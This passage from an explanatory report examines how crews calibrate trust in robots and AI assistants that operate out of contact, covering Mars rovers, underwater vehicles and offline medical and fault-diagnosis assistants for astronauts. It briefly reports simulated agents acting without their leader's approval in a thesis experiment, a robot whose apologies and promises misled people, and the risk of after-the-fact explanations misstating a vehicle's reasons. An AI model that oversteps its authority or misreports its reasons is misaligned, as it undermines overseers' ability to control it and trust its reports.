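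Before each task, the robot simulated its route 100 times and compared the results with a minimum acceptable score. In some tasks, it then reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". A simplified version of the calculation is

confidence = *U* / (*U* + *L*)

Here *U* is the average amount by which results beat the minimum, counting worse results as zero, and *L* is the average shortfall, counting better results as zero. Suppose a robot has an hour to reach its goal. In 80% of simulations it arrives 10 minutes early, and in the rest it is 30 minutes late. *U* is 8 and *L* is 6, so its confidence is 0.57, which counts as "fair". The study described "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations, but this robot would arrive on time 80% of the time. A crew deciding whether to send it out of contact would learn more from "80% likely to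 be on time, otherwise about 30 minutes late".

Teams failed less often when the robot gave accurate reports than when it gave none. They also gave up on more tasks, which lost them three bonus points each, compared with five for a failure, so some of the improvement may have come from stopping early. Self-reported trust rose slightly, but not significantly (p = 0.06 for the robot's capability and p = 0.25 for its reliability). The robot's driving had a much larger effect on trust, with people rating a robot that drove well far higher than one that moved at random about half the time.

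The reports had a clear effect on reliance. Conlon and colleagues measured it as

(robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

The result is +1 if the robot made every move and −1 if the person did. People drove more after unfavourable reports and left more to the robot after favourable ones. But the researchers chose some participants' reports at random, and people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. A robot's self-assessment can therefore improve reliance only if it is accurate. People in the experiment could take over when they saw the robot heading for trouble, but nobody could do that during an outage if a report of "very good" proved misleading.

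An accurate report can also become out of date. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) developed a robot that compares what it observes with what its model predicted. If the difference is large enough, the robot reruns its simulations and sends a new report. The comparison takes about 0.003 seconds and the full reassessment about 46 seconds, so the robot saves time by reassessing only when something unexpected happens.

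In ten demonstrations, a cardboard box blocked the robot's path and its confidence fell to "very bad". A supervisor steered it around the box, its confidence rose to "very good", and the robot continued alone. The supervisor was Conlon himself, so the demonstrations provide no evidence about how other people would respond.

The robot cannot send the crew new reports during an outage, but its confidence can still limit what it does on its own. The crew could tell the underwater vehicle beforehand to turn back if its confidence in completing the survey falls to "bad". They would have to choose this threshold carefully, because a cautious threshold would end useful dives over minor surprises.

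### How Mars rovers gained more freedom

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has gradually allowed its Mars rovers to make more decisions themselves. In 2007, engineers proposed giving a rover one system, called AEGIS, to choose rocks to observe and another to schedule its activities. According to JPL, only AEGIS won approval, and it began operating in 2010. The scheduler may have had to wait partly because a poor schedule could drain the battery, whereas a poor choice of rock only wastes an observation.

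On the Perseverance rover, AEGIS selects targets for SuperCam, an instrument that analyses rock chemistry and minerals from a distance. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* describes how AEGIS can do this during or straight after a long drive, without waiting for instructions from Earth. Scientists decide in advance what kinds of target they want, and AEGIS looks for matches among the rocks in view. It can't take up a new scientific goal on its own.

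Perseverance's onboard scheduler took much longer to reach Mars. JPL began developing it in 2016, started its test campaign in October 2021 and put it into operation on 5 October 2023. People on Earth still write the plan, while the scheduler decides when each activity runs and when the rover sleeps. It revises the schedule when the rover wakes, or when an activity fails or finishes early or late. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the scheduler had carried out more than 400 plans over more than 700 Martian days by December 2025. This is good evidence that the mission relies on the scheduler, but it does not measure how well the staff's trust matches the scheduler's abilities.

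Scheduling on the rover saves time because people on Earth can only estimate how long each activity will take. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) cites data from an earlier rover mission in which activities finished 28% sooner than predicted on average. When an activity finishes early, a rover with a fixed schedule sits idle until the next one is due, but Perseverance can start the next one early.

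Agrawal and colleagues also describe Crosscheck, a tool that shows ground staff why the scheduler left an activity out. The scheduler places activities in order of priority and never moves one afterwards, so an important activity can use up the time or power that a later one needs. Crosscheck works in two steps:

1. It finds the earliest point in the priority order at which the activity no longer fits. It tries the activity halfway up the order, then keeps halving the range that could contain the answer. With 40 activities, this takes about six trial schedules.
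2. It looks for the smallest set of requirements that the scheduler could not meet together. For example, the activity may have to run while the rover is sending data to an orbiter, but its permitted start times may all fall outside that period.

Staff can then change one of those requirements and try again. If the problem is a lack of energy, Crosscheck lists the activities that have used the most.

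Ground staff tested Crosscheck every week during its development. In most cases, they could tell from its notes what to change, although people without a scheduling background found some terms unfamiliar and would need training. This feedback was informal, and Agrawal and colleagues did not measure trust or reliance. But the explanations come before the plan leaves Earth, when staff can still act on them. Because the ground and onboard schedulers use the same core method, staff can also learn how the rover is likely to behave out of contact. Agrawal and colleagues planned to use Crosscheck afterwards too, to find out why activities had failed on Mars.

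Engineers also checked an AI system's work before Perseverance's drives of 8 and 10 December 2025, the first on another planet to follow a route planned by generative AI. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, used orbital images and terrain slopes to produce a path with waypoints, the places where a rover takes up new instructions. Engineers ran the drive commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

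JPL ran these checks to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. A route can pass that test and still be a poor choice, for example if it misses an interesting rock. The AI system was also on Earth, where people could take their time examining its work. Two successful drives are therefore weak evidence about how much to trust a similar system that plans routes on the rover itself.

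After a drive, JPL can compare the planned route with the one the rover took. The rover's own navigation software evaluates several paths during the drive and keeps data about them. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the alternatives as black lines in front of the rover, which helps its human planners see why it chose one path over the others.

### What to report when contact returns

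The underwater vehicle comes back into range at 14:20, just before the crew would have started a search. At noon, the crew had seen ice drifting towards the planned western exit, so they left a command with a relay buoy for the vehicle to use the eastern exit instead. The buoy delivers the command only now, when the vehicle is already at the western edge. Obeying it would send the vehicle back under the ice with little battery to spare.

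The Eurasia Review article treats reconnection as a safety risk because a network can deliver a command intact and on time even though it no longer suits the situation. Before any new command takes effect, the two sides should compare which earlier commands the vehicle carried out, which permissions have expired and what state the vehicle is in. The crew's rule about waiting at the edge gives both sides time to do this.

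The vehicle's first report could read as follows:

1. *Current state.* 14:20, waiting at the western edge, 34% battery, no faults. Reply needed by 15:10.
2. *Departures from the plan.* Skipped lines 7 and 8. Returned 20 minutes late.
3. *Reasons.* The current was 0.4 m/s instead of the forecast 0.2 m/s. Finishing both lines would have used the battery reserve.
4. *Decisions needed.* Sonar shows a possible wreck 500 metres beyond the 10 km limit. Come aboard now, or wait for a fresh battery and a second dive?

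The report after contact returns starts with the current state, because every decision depends on it and the link may fail again at any moment. It then explains any departures from the plan. Decisions for the crew come last because they depend on the rest, but any deadline belongs in the first line. This order is based on what a crew has to do next, and no experiment described here has tested it.

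The survey chief still needs a way to check the vehicle's account. For each decision it makes alone, the vehicle should record the time, the sensor readings, the rule it applied, the options it rejected and the result it predicted. It should also record its software version and remaining resources, as the Eurasia Review article recommends. It should save all of this when it makes the decision, because an explanation it composes only after returning may sound plausible and still be wrong about why it skipped the lines.

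The full record can wait until the crew has the vehicle on board. If the raw data show a current of only 0.2 m/s around lines 7 and 8, the vehicle either misread its sensor or reported the wrong reason. Even when nothing went wrong, the crew can compare the predictions with what happened to learn how far to trust the vehicle's forecasts on the next dive.

### Does repairing trust restore calibration?

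People may trust a robot less after an outage, as some participants in the Bristol study said in interviews. Researchers call attempts to win back lost trust *trust repair*. Trust repair improves calibration only if trust has fallen too low. If a robot identifies 60% of objects correctly and its operator expects 60%, an apology that raises her expectation to 80% repairs her trust but makes her calibration worse.

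| Response to a failure | What it can change | When it helps calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | What people know about the cause | When it is true and shows which tasks the problem affects |
| Apology | How people feel about the AI system | Seldom, unless it also identifies the fault |
| Promise | What people expect next time | When something has improved and people can check it |
| Change of authority | What the AI system may do alone | When it lets people gather new evidence at lower risk |

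*Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) shows how an apology and a promise can mislead. In an online search and rescue game, people decided in each of ten rounds whether to accept a robot's results before seeing them. One robot lost points for the team in every round, and from the third round on it apologised and promised to do better. The number of people who accepted its results rose from 10 to 18 after the first apology. Another robot gained points in every round but began to warn that it would be inaccurate, and the number who accepted its results fell from 23 to 13.

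Both messages therefore moved reliance in the wrong direction. After about two rounds, people began to ignore them. These results are preliminary and have no significance tests. Because the robot combined its apology with a promise, they also can't show which of the two persuaded people.

An explanation gives people something to check. If a vehicle reports that a strong current made it miss two lines, the crew can compare that with its sensor record and trust it less in strong currents, without doubting its work elsewhere. If the link alone caused the silence, it is better for the vehicle to report the times of the outage than to apologize, because an apology might suggest that the vehicle was at fault. In the firefighting game described earlier, an explanation for refusing to help affected trust only once trust was recovering. That experiment measured trust, so it doesn't show whether the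 explanation improved calibration.

In the master's thesis *Put Words into Action*, Kroon (2025) tested whether changing an agent's authority would add to the effect of a promise. Thirty people each led two simulated agents on a search and rescue mission. About a third of the way through, the agents acted without the leader's approval. One of them then promised to do better. In half of the conditions, it also accepted less freedom to act alone and let the leader restrict its cooperation with the other agent. Trust did not differ significantly between the two approaches. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and without a comparison group that received no attempt to repair trust, it can't show whether the promise worked.

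Reducing an AI system's authority limits the damage from another failure, even if it doesn't raise trust. Over a good link, the crew can do this by having the system ask before each important step. A vehicle under the ice can't ask, so the crew would have to give it shorter dives or keep it within range.

The crew can then extend the limits as evidence builds up, but this takes time. They need roughly 29 dives in a row without a failure before they can be fairly confident that the vehicle's failure rate is below 10%, because a vehicle that failed in 10% of dives would still complete 29 in a row about 5% of the time. At two dives a day, that takes about two weeks. They can shorten the wait by testing the repaired function directly, for example by sending the vehicle through strong currents while it is still close enough to call back.

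## What changes when the AI teammate is a language model running without a connection?

In most of the cases so far, the AI system worked at the far end of the link and a person waited for news of it. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language, can also travel with the crew. An astronaut with a sick colleague can question it as often as she likes and get an answer in seconds. But the flight surgeons and engineers who could check its answers are on the other side of the link, so she learns little about whether they are correct, even as she becomes familiar with how the assistant answers.

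Whether the astronaut should wait for doctors on Earth depends on how urgent the problem is. Suppose the assistant recommends the right treatment 80% of the time and the doctors do so 95% of the time. A wrong treatment does 100 units of harm, and getting an answer from Earth takes 44 minutes. Acting on the assistant's advice does 20 units of harm on average, while waiting does 5 plus any harm from the delay. Waiting is better if the delay does less than about 0.34 units of harm a minute (15/44), which may be true of a sprained ankle but not of a blocked airway. An astronaut who acts on unchecked advice in an emergency may therefore be making the right choice.

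### Medical help on board

NASA and Google are developing an assistant for this situation, the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant (CMO-DA). *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* (Kelly, 2025) describes it as a proof of concept that could help a crew's medical officer diagnose and treat symptoms when doctors on Earth are out of reach. Kelly is a vice president at Google, and he gives no figures.

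Jacobs, in *NASA and Google developed an AI medical assistant to keep astronauts healthy*, describes the first round of tests. Three physicians, one of them an astronaut, assessed the assistant's initial examination, history-taking, clinical reasoning and treatment advice on three simulated cases. Its diagnostic accuracy was 88% for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain. The tests followed a format that medical schools use to examine students. Each complaint had only one scenario, so the percentages are probably closer to examination marks than to the share of real patients the assistant would diagnose correctly.

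These scores measure accuracy, but neither account reports how often a medical officer followed the assistant or whether she could tell its good advice from bad. Le (2026), in *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology*, reports that NASA and its partners went on to connect a portable ultrasound scanner to the decision support system and use it during a simulated space mission. Le presents this as a way to reduce the need for help from Earth, but gives no figures for accuracy or reliance.

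Google and NASA are also developing a robot to work alongside the assistant. If an astronaut had severe back pain, the robot could fetch and prepare an ultrasound scanner, while the medical officer would read the images and decide on treatment. TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor* reports that the robot found and moved a medical bag in 85% of early laboratory attempts, and that nobody has confirmed that a complete, space-ready robot exists. According to Infobae, the robot's models can run on small local computers, about 15 of which the team has evaluated, and the robot is meant to work under the crew's direct command.

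The 85% is a success rate for a simple task, and again there is no measure of reliance. But trust in the robot should be easier to calibrate than trust in the medical assistant, because anyone can see that a bag has not arrived, while a wrong diagnosis may look right for days.

### Answers that link back to a document

When no expert is available, the user can instead check the assistant's answer against a manual. The Mars Exploration Telemetry-Driven Information System (METIS) is an assistant under development that would take over much of the work of a ground control centre. One component watches sensor readings for anomalies, a second compares each anomaly with past cases, a third changes the mission schedule and a fourth carries out the new plan. If no past case offers a solution, METIS refers the problem to the ground, so the problem has to wait for the link.

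Bensch, Bensch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Reliable Offline Personal AI Assistant for Long Duration Spaceflight*, propose adding a language model to METIS, so that astronauts can ask questions in their own words. Their main worry is that language models sometimes make things up. Asked how to repair a part during a spacewalk, a model without the right manual might invent plausible steps and recommend an unsuitable tool. They therefore want to combine the model with *retrieval-augmented generation*, which works as follows:

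1. Before the mission, software divides the manuals into passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When the astronaut asks a question, the software does the same with the question and finds the passages whose numbers are closest.
3. The language model receives the question together with those passages and writes an answer.
4. The screen shows the answer with links to the passages.

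An astronaut who follows the link can see whether the manual contains the step she is about to take. Checking is usually worth the effort if it takes only a minute, as the verification account predicts. The links help her catch an error if she opens them and understands what she reads, but they don't ensure reliable answers, as Bensch told Universe Today they do. The passage may come from an old version of the manual, or the model may have drawn a wrong conclusion from a correct passage.

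Bensch and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. The lists of numbers capture the meaning of words better than quantities, so a question about one pressure may bring up a passage about a very different one. The search also covers only stored documents, not live sensor readings. They propose to solve this with a *knowledge graph*, a network of linked facts that can include current readings and connect a procedure to the others it mentions. Astronauts could correct the graph when the assistant gets something wrong, and mission control could review their corrections later. Until that review, the assistant could repeat a crew member's mistaken correction to everyone else on board. The paper is a proposal and reports no trial with users.

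The French space agency CNES has tested an offline assistant with a crew. *AI4U, Digital Assistant for Operations* (Baron, Marche and colleagues, 2025) describes AMAIA, which can search manuals, read sensors and operate equipment without a connection. Six people used its chat interface during a month-long simulated Mars mission at the Mars Desert Research Station, where they could contact mission support only for a limited period each day. They gave positive feedback, especially on how clear, responsive and easy to use the chat was. Baron and colleagues had not yet measured how often its answers were correct, so it is unclear whether the crew's good opinion was deserved.

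In another experiment at the same station, seven people used a language model called Harmony, both in ordinary surroundings and in the isolated habitat. *Human-AI Interaction in Space* (Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu, 2025) reports how their experience of using it changed. User experience matters on a long mission, but studying it leaves a similar gap, because people can enjoy using an assistant that is often wrong.

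### The Daphne trials

The most informative trials tested Daphne, an assistant from Texas A&M University that helps crews handle faults in a spacecraft's life support. It tracks readings such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels, raises an alert when one leaves its normal range, suggests causes and provides procedures. Daphne combines logical rules with data-driven methods, so the trial results may not apply fully to a language model that composes its own advice.

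In a laboratory trial reported by Texas A&M Engineering, graduate students worked in a virtual copy of the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a NASA habitat where volunteers live as if on a space mission. Each student dealt with five anomalies with help from the assistant Daphne and five without. With Daphne, they resolved more anomalies in less time and reported a lower workload. NASA engineers, pilots and other professionals then used Daphne during 45-day stays in HERA itself, where it made no significant difference to how quickly they resolved anomalies. Daniel Selva, who led the work, attributed part of the difference between the two results to the professionals' training and experience.

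In *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, Josan (2024) reports an average trust score of 30.67 for 12 people in the laboratory. The 16 people on four HERA missions averaged 25.95 when they worked alone and 30.60 when they worked in groups of four. The 4.7-point gap between the laboratory and the individual HERA sessions has a standard error of about 4.1 and could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that experts trusted the assistant less than students did.

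Selva (2022), in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, announced two further studies, one on explanations from Daphne and one on Daphne taking the initiative. *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) reports the results on explanations. Thirty people worked with a version of the assistant whose accuracy was high, medium or low, once with explanations and once without. With explanations, they performed better, trusted the assistant more and were more confident in their answers.

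The assistant's accuracy affected people's performance, workload and confidence in their own answers, but had no significant effect on their trust in it. This suggests that trust may be poorly calibrated, since an explanation raised it but a real difference in quality did not measurably change it. The evidence is limited, however, because each person used an assistant with only one level of accuracy and had nothing to compare it with, and groups of about ten people are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

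### How sure does the answer sound?

Bensch and colleagues point out that a language model can present an invented repair step as confidently as a correct one. The model's estimate of its chance of being correct may be wrong, and even a good estimate doesn't help the reader if the wording doesn't convey it.

We can calculate how much less accurate a reader's beliefs are when an assistant sounds equally confident in every answer. Suppose it answers 100 questions, with a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 and a 55% chance on each of the other 40, which makes 79% overall. One way to score the reader's beliefs is to take the difference between the probability she gives each answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), square it and average the results. A lower score is better.

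| What the reader believes | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 95% or 55%, according to the question | 0.13 |
| 79% for every answer | 0.17 |
| 95% for every answer, because they all sound sure | 0.19 |

A reader who knows the assistant's overall record judges its answers better than one who simply trusts its tone. She can judge them better still only if something in each answer shows what kind of question it was.

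Words such as "probably" give a rough sense of confidence, but people can interpret them differently. If one crew member takes "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%, and the procedure calls for action above 75%, they will disagree about what to do. A number avoids this disagreement, provided it is roughly correct.

A language model can write "80% sure" even if such answers are not correct 80% of the time, so its developers have to compare these figures with how often the answers are correct. Another way to gauge confidence is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. On AMAIA's hardware, where answering a question from the manuals took 6 to 8 seconds, five runs in a row would take 30 to 40 seconds. Agreement shows only that the model is consistent. If the stored manual is out of date, all five answers may repeat the same mistake.

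An experiment with Daphne comes close to comparing likelihoods expressed in words with likelihoods expressed as numbers. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) had people diagnose simulated anomalies with two kinds of explanation. Basic explanations described the likelihood of a diagnosis in words, while advanced ones gave it as a number with a detailed justification. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the advanced explanations improved their performance most in those cases.

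This supports telling people more when the assistant is unsure. It doesn't show that the numbers made the difference, because people with the advanced explanations also received the justifications. Dutta and colleagues also measured trust and reliance, and report that all their measures declined when uncertainty was high. Relying less on less certain advice is sensible overall, but people could have rejected more wrong diagnoses, more right ones, or both.

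### A shorter answer need not calibrate worse

Extra length helps calibration only if it helps the reader tell which answers are likely to be right and which are likely to be wrong. Three more paragraphs of fluent medical reasoning may not do that. If they make every answer equally more convincing, they raise the reader's confidence without making the assistant more accurate. With the law school questions described earlier, explanations similarly made people accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong.

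Newer evidence from medicine supports this. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* summarises experiments on diagnosing disease from images, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Clinicians performed best when they saw the AI system's prediction without an explanation. Seeing explanations before forming their own view also made people rely more on the system. The summary suggests that interfaces should have users commit to a first diagnosis before they see the AI's. An astronaut could do this however poor the link, because she is with the patient.

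The Daphne results seem to contradict this, since people did better with explanations, and with more detailed ones when the diagnosis was uncertain. Differences between the tasks may explain this. A crew member can look up a falling oxygen reading cited in a justification, while an explanation of how software read a medical image may be hard to check. The detailed explanations also included numerical likelihoods, which take only a few characters and may account for some of the benefit. None of these experiments varied length alone, so its effect remains uncertain.

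A short answer can still give the crew reasons to doubt it, as in this invented example: "Replace the fan filter first. 70% likely to fix the CO₂ rise. Manual section 4.2. The humidity sensor is off, so a leak is possible." It contains a recommendation, a probability, a source and something the assistant could not check. A page on how carbon dioxide scrubbers work would take longer to read and would not help the crew judge whether this diagnosis is right.

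Some cuts remove information the crew needs. Removing "70% likely" from that answer would save only a few characters and leave the crew to judge its likelihood from tone alone. Removing the manual section would make the answer slower to check.

### When a smaller model takes over

Some assistants could switch to a local model whenever the connection drops. A ship's medic might normally get answers from a large model in a data centre on land, and from a smaller model on the ship's own computer when the satellite link fails. The smaller model is less reliable, but the chat window may look the same.

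Her earlier experience can then mislead her. Suppose the large model is right 92% of the time and the small one 70%. In the simple counting model, a medic who starts with two successes and two failures and sees the large model get 92 of 100 answers right reaches a trust of 94/104, or 0.90. The link then fails, and the small model gets seven of its first ten answers right. If she adds these to the same count, her trust falls only to 101/114, or 0.89. She would need about 320 answers from the small model to bring her trust within five percentage points of its real reliability. If she had kept a separate count for the small model, starting again from two successes and two failures, her trust in it after ten answers would be 9/14, or 0.64.

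The link also affects who can catch a mistake. Suppose a doctor on land reviews the advice whenever the link works and catches four out of five errors. The advice is wrong 8% of the time when the link works, so wrong advice gets past the doctor in 1.6% of cases (8% × 1/5). During an outage, the advice is wrong 30% of the time and nobody reviews it, so the medic has to catch every error herself.

Jacobs wrote that CMO-DA, one of the assistants described above, ran on Google's cloud service. Dagens PS's *Google och NASA utvecklar robotläkare för rymden*, citing the technology site The Register, says it runs locally on hardware that imitates the space station's computers. If both are right, the published scores may come from a different set-up from the one a crew would use. A local version could score as well, but someone would have to test it.

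Bensch and colleagues suggest keeping a backup assistant that works from an archived knowledge graph and can take over if the main one fails. Its information would be as old as the archive. AMAIA switches between two methods in normal operation. A simple classifier handles common requests, such as turning on a light, in about 0.2 seconds, and passes anything it doesn't recognise to a language model that takes 5 to 12 seconds. A user might learn to tell from the wait which one had answered, but the interface could label each answer with its source.

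### What the assistant should disclose

A notice that only says "offline mode" won't help a medic who doesn't know what the offline model does worse. It should tell her something she can act on:

| What to disclose | Example | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is running | "Offline model: right in 7 of 10 test cases like this. Usual model: 9 of 10." | Wait for the link, or look for another sign before treating |
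| How old its data are | "Drug guidance from 3 March. Last blood pressure reading 40 minutes ago." | Take a new reading |
| What it can't check | "Cannot see the rash or confirm the patient's allergies." | Look, and ask the patient |

The first line could change her decision. Suppose a wrong treatment again counts as a loss of 100, the link should return in an hour, and the delay would count as a loss of 12. The doctor on land is right 95% of the time, so waiting loses 17 on average. Acting on the large model's advice would lose 8, but acting on the small model's loses 30. If she doesn't know that the model has changed, she will treat the patient at once when she should wait.

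The label should appear on each answer as well as at the top of the screen, because a conversation may contain answers from both models. If the link keeps dropping for a few seconds at a time, she will learn to ignore the frequent notices. The assistant could keep using the small model until the link has worked for several minutes. It could also save the advice it gave offline and send it for review when contact returns, starting with treatments that someone can still change.

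No published study of CMO-DA, AMAIA, Harmony or Daphne tests whether such notices improve reliance. The closest evidence, from the good-link experiments described earlier, is mixed. An updated confidence display helped pilots deal with icing, but in the convoy experiment, showing the age of a fog report cancelled the benefit of the explanation. A notice such as "Drug guidance from 3 March" could be just as hard to interpret unless the assistant also states whether the guidance for that drug tends to change.
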